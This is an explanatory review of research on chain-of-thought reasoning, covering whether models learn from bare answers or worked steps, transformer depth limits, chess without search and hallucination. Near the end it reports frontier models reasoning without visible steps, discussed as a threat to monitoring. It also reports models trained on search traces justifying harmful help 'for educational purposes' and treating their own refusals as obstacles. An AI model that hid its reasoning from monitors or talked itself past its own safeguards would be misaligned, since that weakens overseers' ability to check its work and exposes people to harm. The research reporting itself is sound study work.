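Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested how soon this difficulty appears on an image task. Each question consisted of k small black-and-white pictures, each showing one straight line that sloped up or down. The answer depended on whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One network gave each picture a score, and a second network combined the scores into an answer.

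They trained this pair of networks in two ways. The end-to-end version learned from the final answer alone, while the other also learned from labels for the slope of each line. With the slope labels, training reached a good solution within 2,500 updates for every k they tried. The end-to-end version had 20,000 updates and succeeded with one or two pictures, but did no better than chance with three.

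A network can easily learn either half of the task, recognizing a slope or computing the parity of three bits. But until the first network can recognize slopes, its scores are useless to the second, and the final answer gives the first network almost no indication of how to improve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the useful signal in the gradient relative to the noise at the start of training, and found that it became extremely small with three or more pictures. They therefore attribute the failure to an uninformative gradient, rather than to the more familiar problem of training getting stuck at a setting that no small change improves.

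Parity is an extreme case because misreading one picture always reverses the answer. In most schoolwork, a partly correct method gets some of the answers right, and a learner can improve from there. The networks also had no earlier training. A network that could already tell an upward line from a downward one would only have to learn the parity of three bits. Pretraining may give language models similar component skills for many tasks, which would make answers far more useful to them than to these networks.

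### When the steps come from people

The theorems that favor training on chains assume that some rule in the learner's class produced every chain in the training data, token by token. The steps people publish probably don't meet this assumption. Someone might try dozens of expressions for the 24 puzzle before writing "divide 8 by 3 − 8/3" as the first step, which is correct but leaves out the earlier attempts. A rule that goes straight from the numbers to that line would have to do the search without writing it down, and the class may not contain such a rule.

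Altabaa and colleagues, in their work on CoT information, show that chains can do harm with an example in which some rule in the class gets every answer right but no rule reproduces any of the chains. A learner that tries to match the chains has no basis for choosing a rule, because all the rules fail equally. It would do better to ignore the chains and learn from the answers alone. The example is artificially extreme, since a human's steps usually have something to do with the answer, but it means that the theorems don't justify adding just any written steps to the training data.

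The theorems also assume that each question has a single correct answer, usually one token long. Hanneke and colleagues point out that this suits yes/no questions but not theorem proving, where many proofs may be valid. Even when a question has only one answer, people may reach it by different methods and write different chains. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much a mixture of such chains would help. The theorems further assume a finite VC dimension, which excludes cases where the next step is hard to predict but the final answer is easy to predict.

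The framework also fits pretrained language models poorly because its theorems count the examples needed in the worst case, when the rule could be anywhere in the class. A pretrained model has already seen a great deal of text and starts with strong tendencies toward some methods, so it may need far fewer examples.

A language model's training data mixes finished answers with some worked solutions, so it falls between the two cases in the theorems, answers alone and full chains of reasoning. Joshi and colleagues leave open how few full chains would make learning computationally feasible if the supply of answers were unlimited.

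## How much can a model work out without writing its steps down?

Those theorems don't account for a language model's fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute when it answers immediately. Complexity theorists have worked out which problems this limit rules out. In practice, models often fail on problems well within the limit, because training on answers doesn't teach them a method that their layers could carry out.

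### One pass through the layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token's list separately. A layer reads only the output of the layer below it. A result that first appears in layer 7 can therefore affect layer 8 and above, but never layer 3, even at a later position in the text. So in a 12-layer model, no chain of dependent steps can run through more than 12 layers. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but it does not raise this limit.

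Writing a token lets a model do more computation in sequence. In a 12-layer model, the output of layer 12 determines the next token, which the model then reads in at layer 1, so layer 1 can use something that layer 12 worked out. After ten written tokens, the model can have put its work through 120 layers in sequence. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth".

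How much the extra depth matters depends on the problem. Suppose the question is a string of a thousand 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. A person would count along the string, but attention can average the whole string in a single layer, and the average gives the number of 1s. Now suppose five cups stand in a row and the question lists a thousand shuffles. A person would follow the shuffles in order to find where the cups end up. A quicker method is to combine neighboring shuffles in pairs, which leaves 500, and repeat until one is left. This takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of shuffles, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

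The first of these problems is parity, which the networks of Wies and colleagues and of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues failed to learn from answers alone. Parity is easy to compute once a network has learned which positions count. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that one layer is enough in practice.

### Problems that don't fit in one pass

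Complexity theorists sort problems by the circuits that can solve them. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. These gates can take any number of inputs, and some output whichever value most of their inputs have. NC¹ lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the question's length, as the number of rounds does for the cups, but each gate takes at most two inputs. NC¹ contains everything in TC⁰. Most theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC⁰, and the cups are a standard candidate.

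According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. Feng and colleagues used this limit to study two school tasks, evaluating bracketed arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They did the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime so that each number would fit in a single token.

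Feng and colleagues studied models that answer immediately, with any fixed number of layers and a width (the length of the model's lists of numbers) that grows as any fixed power of the question's length. They proved that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, there is some length at which no setting of the parameters gets every question right. A model that writes out its working needs only five layers for arithmetic and four for equations, and its width doesn't have to grow. It can simplify the expression by one operation per line, as a reader of Plus did with the 24 puzzle. The model that answers immediately is limited by how much of the work has to happen in order, rather than by how much work there is.

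They also trained transformers on these tasks and two others. The models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. With enough worked examples, models learned to write out whole solutions, and these models also did well on questions longer than those in their training data.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer that writes t tokens before answering can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps. They also proved that if the question has n tokens, the transformer can't do anything that would take a Turing machine much more than t² + n² steps.

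For a question of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic number of written tokens is around ten. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which so few would help. With around a thousand tokens, the model can run any finite automaton. That is enough to track the cups, because five cups have only 120 arrangements and the automaton can use one state for each. With around a million tokens, the model can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

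The constructions behind these abilities use an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered architecture. The claim that a model *needs* the written tokens also depends on unproven assumptions about complexity classes, such as TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits, showing that a model that writes T tokens can compute whatever a circuit with T gates can. This complements the general theorem of Wies and colleagues, which covers what a model can learn when someone supplies the intermediate results, by showing what a model can compute when it writes them itself.

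They also treated rounding more realistically, by giving every number inside the model a fixed number of bits. In one pass, such a model can't even tell whether a long enough string contains more 1s than 0s. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

Written steps might instead help by showing the model a method to copy. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that telling a model to think step by step also helps, and so does showing it examples whose steps are wrong. Both observations suggest that the extra computation matters in itself, although a pretrained model may already know the method and only need a prompt to use it. They also trained transformers from examples on three tasks that seem to require steps to be done in order, including one like the cups. The models needed only a few layers with written steps, but without them they needed a great many layers or failed altogether.

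The theorems are about questions that are "long enough", which can mean absurdly long. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) makes this point about another theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, which guarantees that a transformer will fail on certain tasks of depth L when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention mechanisms working in parallel in each layer, d is the size of the lists of numbers they handle, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the question. For a depth of 1 and a tiny model with H = 8, d = 64 and p = 16, the left side is 8,192, so n would have to be above 10⁶², which is far more text than exists. The figure for the cups is less extreme, since 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 shuffles if a model could carry out one round per layer.

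So these theorems don't explain why a model multiplies two five-digit numbers incorrectly. They also show only what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may never find that setting.

### Taking the steps away gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, to do long multiplication. They gave it 808,000 questions and answers for each size of problem, with no working. It correctly answered 29% of test problems with four-digit numbers, 1% with five-digit numbers and none with seven or nine digits. When the training examples included the working and the model wrote out its own, it got essentially everything right at every size.

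Deng and colleagues then taught the model to answer without written steps by removing the steps a little at a time. For 12 × 34, the written steps are the partial products 48 and 360, followed by the answer, 408. The training data has each number's digits in reverse order, which makes them easier to predict because carrying starts from the last digit. A complete example has the question, then 84 + 063, then 804. They first trained the model on complete examples, then deleted the first token of the written steps from every example and continued training, then deleted the second, and so on until only the question and answer remained.

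Multiplying two nine-digit numbers step by step takes 246 tokens. The researchers deleted eight tokens per pass through the training data, so removing all the steps took about 31 passes. The final model wrote no steps and got 99% of the products right. It can't have memorized the answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers.

The model that scored zero and the model that scored 99% both had 12 layers and had to produce the answer immediately. Twelve layers were therefore enough for the task, but training on answers had failed to find parameters that could do it. Deng and colleagues explain that written steps normally guide the model during training and serve as scratch paper when it answers. Their method uses the steps to guide training but gradually removes them, so that the model learns to answer without scratch paper.

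Twelve layers can replace 246 tokens of working because much of the working doesn't have to happen in order. For example, nine-digit multiplication needs 81 products of single digits, and a model can compute all of them at once. So the length of a written solution is a poor guide to how many layers a model needs.

The gradual route is fragile. On seven-digit numbers, training failed when Deng and colleagues deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight. Deleting from the end of the working also did much worse than deleting from the beginning. They suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions left to do them internally. They also show two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, and one failed.

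At 11 digits, the model never managed to multiply without writing out any working. When it still wrote out part of the working, it got more than 70% of products right, at four times the speed of writing everything. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity, but a similar diagnosis would have been wrong for a failure the year before. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), by Deng and other colleagues, trained models to imitate the internal states of a teacher that wrote its steps out. On five-digit numbers, GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, reached 96%, while GPT-2 Small, which has 12, reached only 10%. Gradual removal later got GPT-2 Small to 95%, so 12 layers were enough.

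Training can also find good parameters without written steps. Deng and colleagues cite work by Shen and others, who got GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by training it on a mixture of short and long problems. The answers to short problems probably partly replace the missing steps, because they let the model learn simple products and carrying before it has to combine them. Web text also mixes easy questions with hard ones, so a model may learn more from finished answers than an experiment with problems of a single difficulty would suggest.

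Researchers disagree about why ordinary training fails here, but the two explanations below both imply that the original transformer was large enough. The middle digits of a nine-digit multiplication depend on as many as nine pairs of digits, plus carries from everything to their right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internals of a model trained by gradual removal and found that it had learned to combine these distant digits. The paper attributes the failure of ordinary training to gradient descent on the usual prediction loss, which doesn't lead a model to learn such long-range connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to the layout instead. If the digits' products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells, and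 a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Gradually removing the written steps helped less with word problems. On a standard set of grade-school questions, it raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a much larger model, from 38% to 51% without written steps, compared with 68% when the model wrote them. Phi-3 improved only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with steps. The steps are probably harder to absorb because each word problem calls for a different combination of them, whereas long multiplication is a single procedure that the model can practice hundreds of thousands of times.

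### Chess without search

In Deng's experiments, the model trained on written steps before it had to answer without them. A chess experiment is closer to learning from finished answers, because its model trained only on the results of a search.

Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken about 24 years to compute one after another. The continuations that Stockfish explored are the latent variable z here, and the training data did not include them.

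They trained a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. It reads a position and one possible move, then predicts which of 128 ranges the chance of winning falls into. To play, it scores each legal move this way and chooses the best, without ever playing out the opponent's reply.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. That rating isn't comparable with ratings from games between programs. In a tournament among programs, the transformer was rated 2299, and the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data was rated 2711. Under the usual rating formula, the transformer would be expected to score about 9% against that version, counting a draw as half a win. The transformer also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%.

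Memorization can't account for this, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in it. But Ruoss and colleagues couldn't close the gap to Stockfish. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million raised the tournament rating by 234 points, and roughly doubling the size again added only 40. They suggest that further progress may need a different architecture or better training, rather than just a larger model.

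In the same tournament, searching ahead added more than 400 rating points each to two other networks that already judged positions well. Leela Chess Zero's evaluation network was rated 2418 without search and 2858 with it. The network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, was rated 1992 without search and 2470 with it.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their results are strong evidence that a model can imitate the *outputs* of a search it never saw, but much weaker evidence that it learned to search. Ratings and puzzle scores don't show whether the transformer follows a few continuations internally or recognizes patterns that tend to go with winning positions.

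The chess data also held far more information than most finished text. It included evaluations of about 29 moves for each position, all from the same very strong player. An ordinary game record shows only the move someone chose, without an evaluation, and that move may be a blunder. A model that learns from published answers usually has data more like the game record.

### Where frontier models stand

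Recent measurements are evidence against the expectation that models without a chain of thought would stay bad at things people can't do by intuition. In December 2025, Redwood Research gave models fairly easy math problems and made them answer immediately. It reported each model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the problems that the model gets right half the time. The human times were rough, because another model estimated how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would need.

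Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved so much on earlier models that the existing tests had too few long tasks to measure it properly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with an outer range of eight minutes to an hour. One reader objected that the upper end depends on assuming Astra would fail every longer task, and that Astra may not have a well-defined horizon, because its success rate doesn't fall smoothly as tasks get longer.

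The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also describes frontier models as increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, gives figures for mathematics. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

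A student who takes forty minutes on a problem spends some of that time writing, checking and trying things that fail, so the solution needs fewer consecutive steps than the time suggests. As with multiplication, a model may also be able to do in parallel what a person does one step at a time.

Astra may also be able to do more sequential computation per token than its predecessors. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs a token through the same layers several times before it writes anything. The limit on consecutive steps then depends on the number of repetitions as well as the number of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes measuring this capacity by circuit depth, because that separates work a model can do in parallel from work it has to do in order.

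OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining also tend to reason better without a chain of thought. So do models with certain changes to their architecture.

OpenAI's and the institute's findings fit the argument that predicting finished text rewards hidden reasoning, but neither shows that finished text is the cause. The institute compared models that differ in many ways, including size, architecture, training data and later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's link to pretraining is narrower, but a model can get better at predicting text because it has more parameters, more data or better data. A model might also learn a procedure from text that spells out its steps and later learn to carry it out internally, as GPT-2 Small did with multiplication. To isolate the effect of finished text,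 researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without its worked steps, then compare what each could do in a single pass.

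## What do models learn from bare answers, polished solutions and full records of search?

Researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind since at least 2021. They train copies of a model on similar problems and vary how much of the work the training text shows: only the answer, a tidy solution, or the full search, including mistakes. A complication in most of these experiments is that a model trained on written steps also writes steps when it answers, so it gets more computation as well as more instruction.

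### Writing out the carries

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the written steps a *scratchpad*. For 29 + 57, they gave the model a line for each column: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries nothing, so the answer is 86. They gave the comparison models only the question and 86. Both groups started from the same pretrained transformers, with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, and were trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits.

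Models with scratchpads could do these sums above a certain size, while models without them failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, which neither group had seen, the models without scratchpads failed completely, while larger models with scratchpads did better than smaller ones.

Nye and colleagues then took models that had learned with scratchpads and trained them to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad. So the steps seem to have helped mainly because the model could use them while answering. But training on steps can also help a model that answers without them. Deng and colleagues later taught models to multiply without written steps by gradually removing the steps during training.

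Scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials by having them write down the value of each term before adding the terms up. After training on 10,000 examples, an 8-billion-parameter model got 50.7% of new problems right with a scratchpad and 31.8% without one.

The last task was to predict the output of a Python program. The scratchpad listed each line as the program ran it, with the value of every variable afterwards. On small artificial programs, a 137-billion-parameter model reached 41.5% with this record and 20% without it. On programs written by people, though, bare answers did better at first. Trained on only 374 programming tasks, the model that answered directly got 10.3% of the test tasks right and the scratchpad model got 5.1%. Nye and colleagues then added 17,000 programs that the model had written itself, along with what happened when a computer ran them. The scratchpad model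 rose to 17.3%, while the direct model fell to 5.1%. The original 374 tasks were probably too few for the model to learn to write such long, exact records.

### Leaving the mistakes in

Long addition never requires a person to try something and go back. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a scratchpad stores earlier results but doesn't keep alternative candidates. Number puzzles require trying alternatives. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used these puzzles to test whether a model learns more from a clean solution or from a messy search.

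Their puzzle, Countdown, is the 24 puzzle with a different target each time. In one example the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The clean solution has three steps: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18.

The search version turns a program's whole search into lines of text. Each line gives the numbers now available, an operation to try, or the numbers left after that operation. Every position has a label so a later line can return to it. In an example with the same four numbers, the program tries five operations on the starting numbers, then five more from each result. After 30 positions, it returns to one where it had computed 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, and finishes with 30 − 12 = 18.

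Gandhi and colleagues trained two 250-million-parameter transformers from scratch on 500,000 puzzles, with the same number of updates. One was given a clean solution to every puzzle. The other was given searches by simple programs using 12 strategies, and 43% of those searches never reached the target. On new puzzles, the search-trained model solved 51% and the other solved 26%. The pattern was similar for targets absent from the training data. Further training on correct solutions added five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the original programs had failed to solve.

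The search model had an advantage besides its training data, because it could try dozens of combinations in one answer while the other model followed a single path. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The search model used it on one long search, and the clean-solution model used it on many separate attempts. Both models had 17 million parameters and were trained on Countdown. The clean solutions came from the same searches with the failed branches cut out, so the clean-solution model didn't see any extra solved puzzles, but this time it did better than the search model.

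Qin and colleagues give two reasons why the search model did worse than the clean-solution model. First, it had copied the flaws of the program that produced its training data, and it got many of the same puzzles wrong. Making it larger didn't help. Second, it had learned to write down steps that it could have done internally. When the researchers left one step out of each written search, the model roughly caught up with the clean-solution model.

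On hard sudoku boards, however, the search model did better at every size Qin and colleagues tried. The program that produced its training data solved 98% of the boards, compared with 57% of the Countdown puzzles, so the sudoku training data was better. They also point to the length of the search, since a hard sudoku has about 60 empty cells, while Countdown takes only three operations.

Reinforcement learning then changed the result on Countdown. The search model rose to nearly 70%, well above the program it had copied. The clean-solution model became much better on its first attempt, but its attempts also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. The comparison also depends on being able to pick out a correct attempt, which is easy for Countdown but harder for a legal opinion, where a reader given a hundred attempts would have to work out which one was good.

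### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Style also matters in most published text, which is more like an explanation or an essay than a Countdown solution. In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Their training data included about 50,000 conversations users had shared online.

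Crowd workers compared answers from models trained on ChatGPT's answers with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes did worse. Training on more ChatGPT answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

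Gudibande and colleagues print two answers to a technical question about reinforcement learning, one from ChatGPT and one from a model trained to imitate it. Both answers open with an overview, list the differences between two methods and end with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct while the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

This is good evidence that style is easier to copy than ability, but not that missing reasoning was the cause, because Gudibande and colleagues didn't train any models on reasoning for comparison. They blame the open models' weaker pretraining, which a comparatively small set of answers couldn't make up for. The same method worked well on a narrow task, where a model trained on 6,000 questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT on such questions. Those answers depend on recalling facts, so they leave out little reasoning.

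### New values for the face cards

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared imitation, in the form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with reinforcement learning (RL) on the 24 puzzle, this time as a card game. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on puzzles in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the instructions included the new values. Imitation lowered the success rate on the test puzzles from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Imitation cut the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

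The two groups differed in more than whether they saw reasoning. The model trained with reinforcement learning could read a program's feedback on each attempt and try again. It had also already gone through some imitation training, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to get answers in a stable format. They didn't test imitation of long reasoning, so we can't tell from their result whether imitation failed because of the method or because of what the model imitated.

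Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) added that comparison in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They trained two models on 10,000 of the same card puzzles. They first investigated what had gone wrong by telling a model that the face cards had new values but marking its answers as if the cards still counted as 10. Llama-3.1-8B got 68% right by this marking, close to its 71% on ordinary puzzles. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training.

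They then varied the instruction during training, added written reasoning, or did both. For Llama, the success rates were as follows, in percent:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
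| Reasoning, varied instructions | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

The third column of results shows the test that Chu and colleagues used, which combines a new rule with numbers above 10, which never came up in training. Once the rules varied in training, bare answers were enough to teach Llama to follow a new rule, but they didn't prepare it for larger numbers or a fifth card. Reasoning helped a lot with larger numbers and somewhat with a fifth card.

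These figures probably slightly overstate how much the reasoning helps. The reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on the same game with reinforcement learning, so the models that imitated it benefited indirectly from that training. Lin and colleagues also kept only Qwen3-8B's correct attempts, and they chose which version of each model to report by its average score on these same tests.

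Training on reasoning didn't always give better results, either. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, Qwen solved 64% of puzzles on a larger grid after training on bare moves and 53% after training on reasoning. With a second box instead of a larger grid, it solved 35% after training on bare moves and 57% after training on reasoning. This may be because a larger grid mostly needs more of the same moves, whereas two boxes can get in each other's way.

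### The same questions with and without the thinking

The closest test of what published solutions leave out is by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They took about 20,000 math questions and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, write a long exploration followed by a tidy solution. They kept only responses with the right final answer. One set of training data had the exploration and the solution, and another had the same solutions with the exploration deleted. A third set had solutions written by people, and a fourth had long explorations of Countdown puzzles. For Qwen3-14B, the scores after eight passes through the data were, in percent:

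| Training text | Competition math (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Exploration and solution | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Solution only | 17.0 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solution | 14.0 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown exploration | 41.7 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

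Training on tidy solutions barely improved the model's score on competition math, and adding the exploration raised it by another 49 points. Even training on explorations of a simple number game improved math more than training on tidy math solutions did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures, such as backtracking and checking, that it could use on other subjects. This is the best evidence here that the discarded exploration is worth training on. But the comparison controlled only for the questions and the number of passes, not for the amount of text. The model could also write at length during the test, so some of the 49 points must come from the extra computation, as with Nye's scratchpads.

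The model did worse on all four tests after training on the human-written solutions. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of those solutions, since they were often short and some had missing steps. The machine-written solutions were also checked for correctness and came from a model in the same family as the student. The shared family can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM2.5-20B, from another developer, also got worse at math and programming after training on the human solutions.

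The benefit of training on the explorations depended on the model and on how long it was trained. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved a lot at math but little or not at all on several other tests, and some scores fell before they recovered. A researcher who stopped early could easily conclude that the training doesn't generalize. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained almost nothing or got worse after all eight passes. It kept producing very long answers, which suggests that it had copied the look of exploration without learning to use it. Qwen3-8B did no better at programming with the explorations than with tidy solutions alone.

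Training on explorations also made all three main models more willing to help with harmful requests, much more than training on tidy solutions did, although the training data was only math. After training on explorations, Qwen3-14B often used phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify helping. Ren and colleagues suspect that a model trained to keep looking for a way past obstacles starts to treat its own refusal as an obstacle.

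### When bare answers do as well

Some tasks may not have a useful chain of steps to write down. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two research ideas will work better. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on answers scored 63.4% on a separately built test. Four versions that reasoned before answering, all of which also had reinforcement learning, scored between 56.5% and 67.5%. A forecast like this may depend on many weak associations between kinds of ideas and their results, which are hard to set out as an argument.

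In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), by contrast, models had to answer from documents that contradicted each other, or refuse if the evidence was too poor. Training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning beat training them on answers alone on every measure, with nearly the same examples. Answer quality was 11.6 points higher for Llama and 16.8 points higher for Qwen. The largest gain was in refusing only when a refusal was right. A bare refusal doesn't show the model which documents conflicted or why that mattered.

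Training on reasoning can also give poor results. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning from two strong models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning reached a much lower training loss than those trained on gpt-oss's, but did worse on reasoning tests. Removing examples that switched direction too often improved the results. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), plain imitation of reasoning made a 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, and some of its answers never ended. The developers got better results by training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the single token the larger model wrote.

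A model that can already reason may not need more examples of reasoning. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) trains Qwen3.5 models to answer questions by calling software tools. The models did better when the loss covered only the tool calls and final answers than when it also covered the reasoning. When the 9-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate the reasoning too, it did worse on two of three measures than the original model with its reasoning switched on.

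Leaving reasoning out of the loss is different from leaving it out of the training text. If every training example goes straight from the question to the answer, a reasoning model may learn to stop writing its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this failure in small models trained on science questions.

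## Does imitating answers teach a model to guess with confidence?

A writer who has looked up or worked out an answer usually just states it. A model trained to imitate the text learns to state answers the same way, even when it lacks the information the writer had. Several researchers think this is one reason language models *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods as fact.

### Ten equally likely answers

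Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a model has no information about which is right. The people who wrote the training examples for this and similar questions looked up each answer and stated it without hedging, so "I don't know" never appears in the training data.

The model does best by giving each of the ten answers a probability of 0.1, which makes its loss ln 10, or about 2.30. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", each answer would have a probability of 0.05, and the loss would rise to about 3.00. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I don't know" toward zero. On new questions of this kind, the model states one of the ten answers without hedging and is wrong 90% of the time.

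The model's probabilities are accurate, since each answer has a one in ten chance of being right. But a user sees only one answer, worded as if someone had looked it up.

Adding answers where people admit they don't know wouldn't solve this. Suppose 30% of the writers hadn't looked anything up and wrote "I don't know", and nothing in the questions showed which writers these were. The model would write "I don't know" 30% of the time, even on questions it could answer, because it would be copying how often the writers didn't know.

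John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he pictured a pretrained model as a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already has that fact, it learns to answer from the facts it has. If the question is instead about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has no facts about the film, the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer anyway. The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, as Gudibande and colleagues did.

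Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. When the model doesn't know the answer, training it to imitate one may lead it to memorize that answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or the model may generalize and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, because invented answers are usually wrong and would earn low scores. But a model that never produces "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase by imitation first.

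One reader of Goldberg's post objected that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, the model should learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would in pretraining. Another pointed to OpenAI results in which supervised fine-tuning made models hallucinate less than they did after pretraining alone. That result is compatible with the argument, because fine-tuning also includes many answers the model knows. The first objection is harder to dismiss without an experiment.

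An older version of the argument covers missing calculations as well as missing facts. Suppose people doing a task can pay a small fee to use a calculator. A model that is worse than they are at mental arithmetic should use the calculator more often, but imitation teaches it to use it exactly as often as they do. The rest of the time, it has to write down the result of a sum it can't do, so it guesses, and its output doesn't show that it guessed.

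### When a guess becomes evidence

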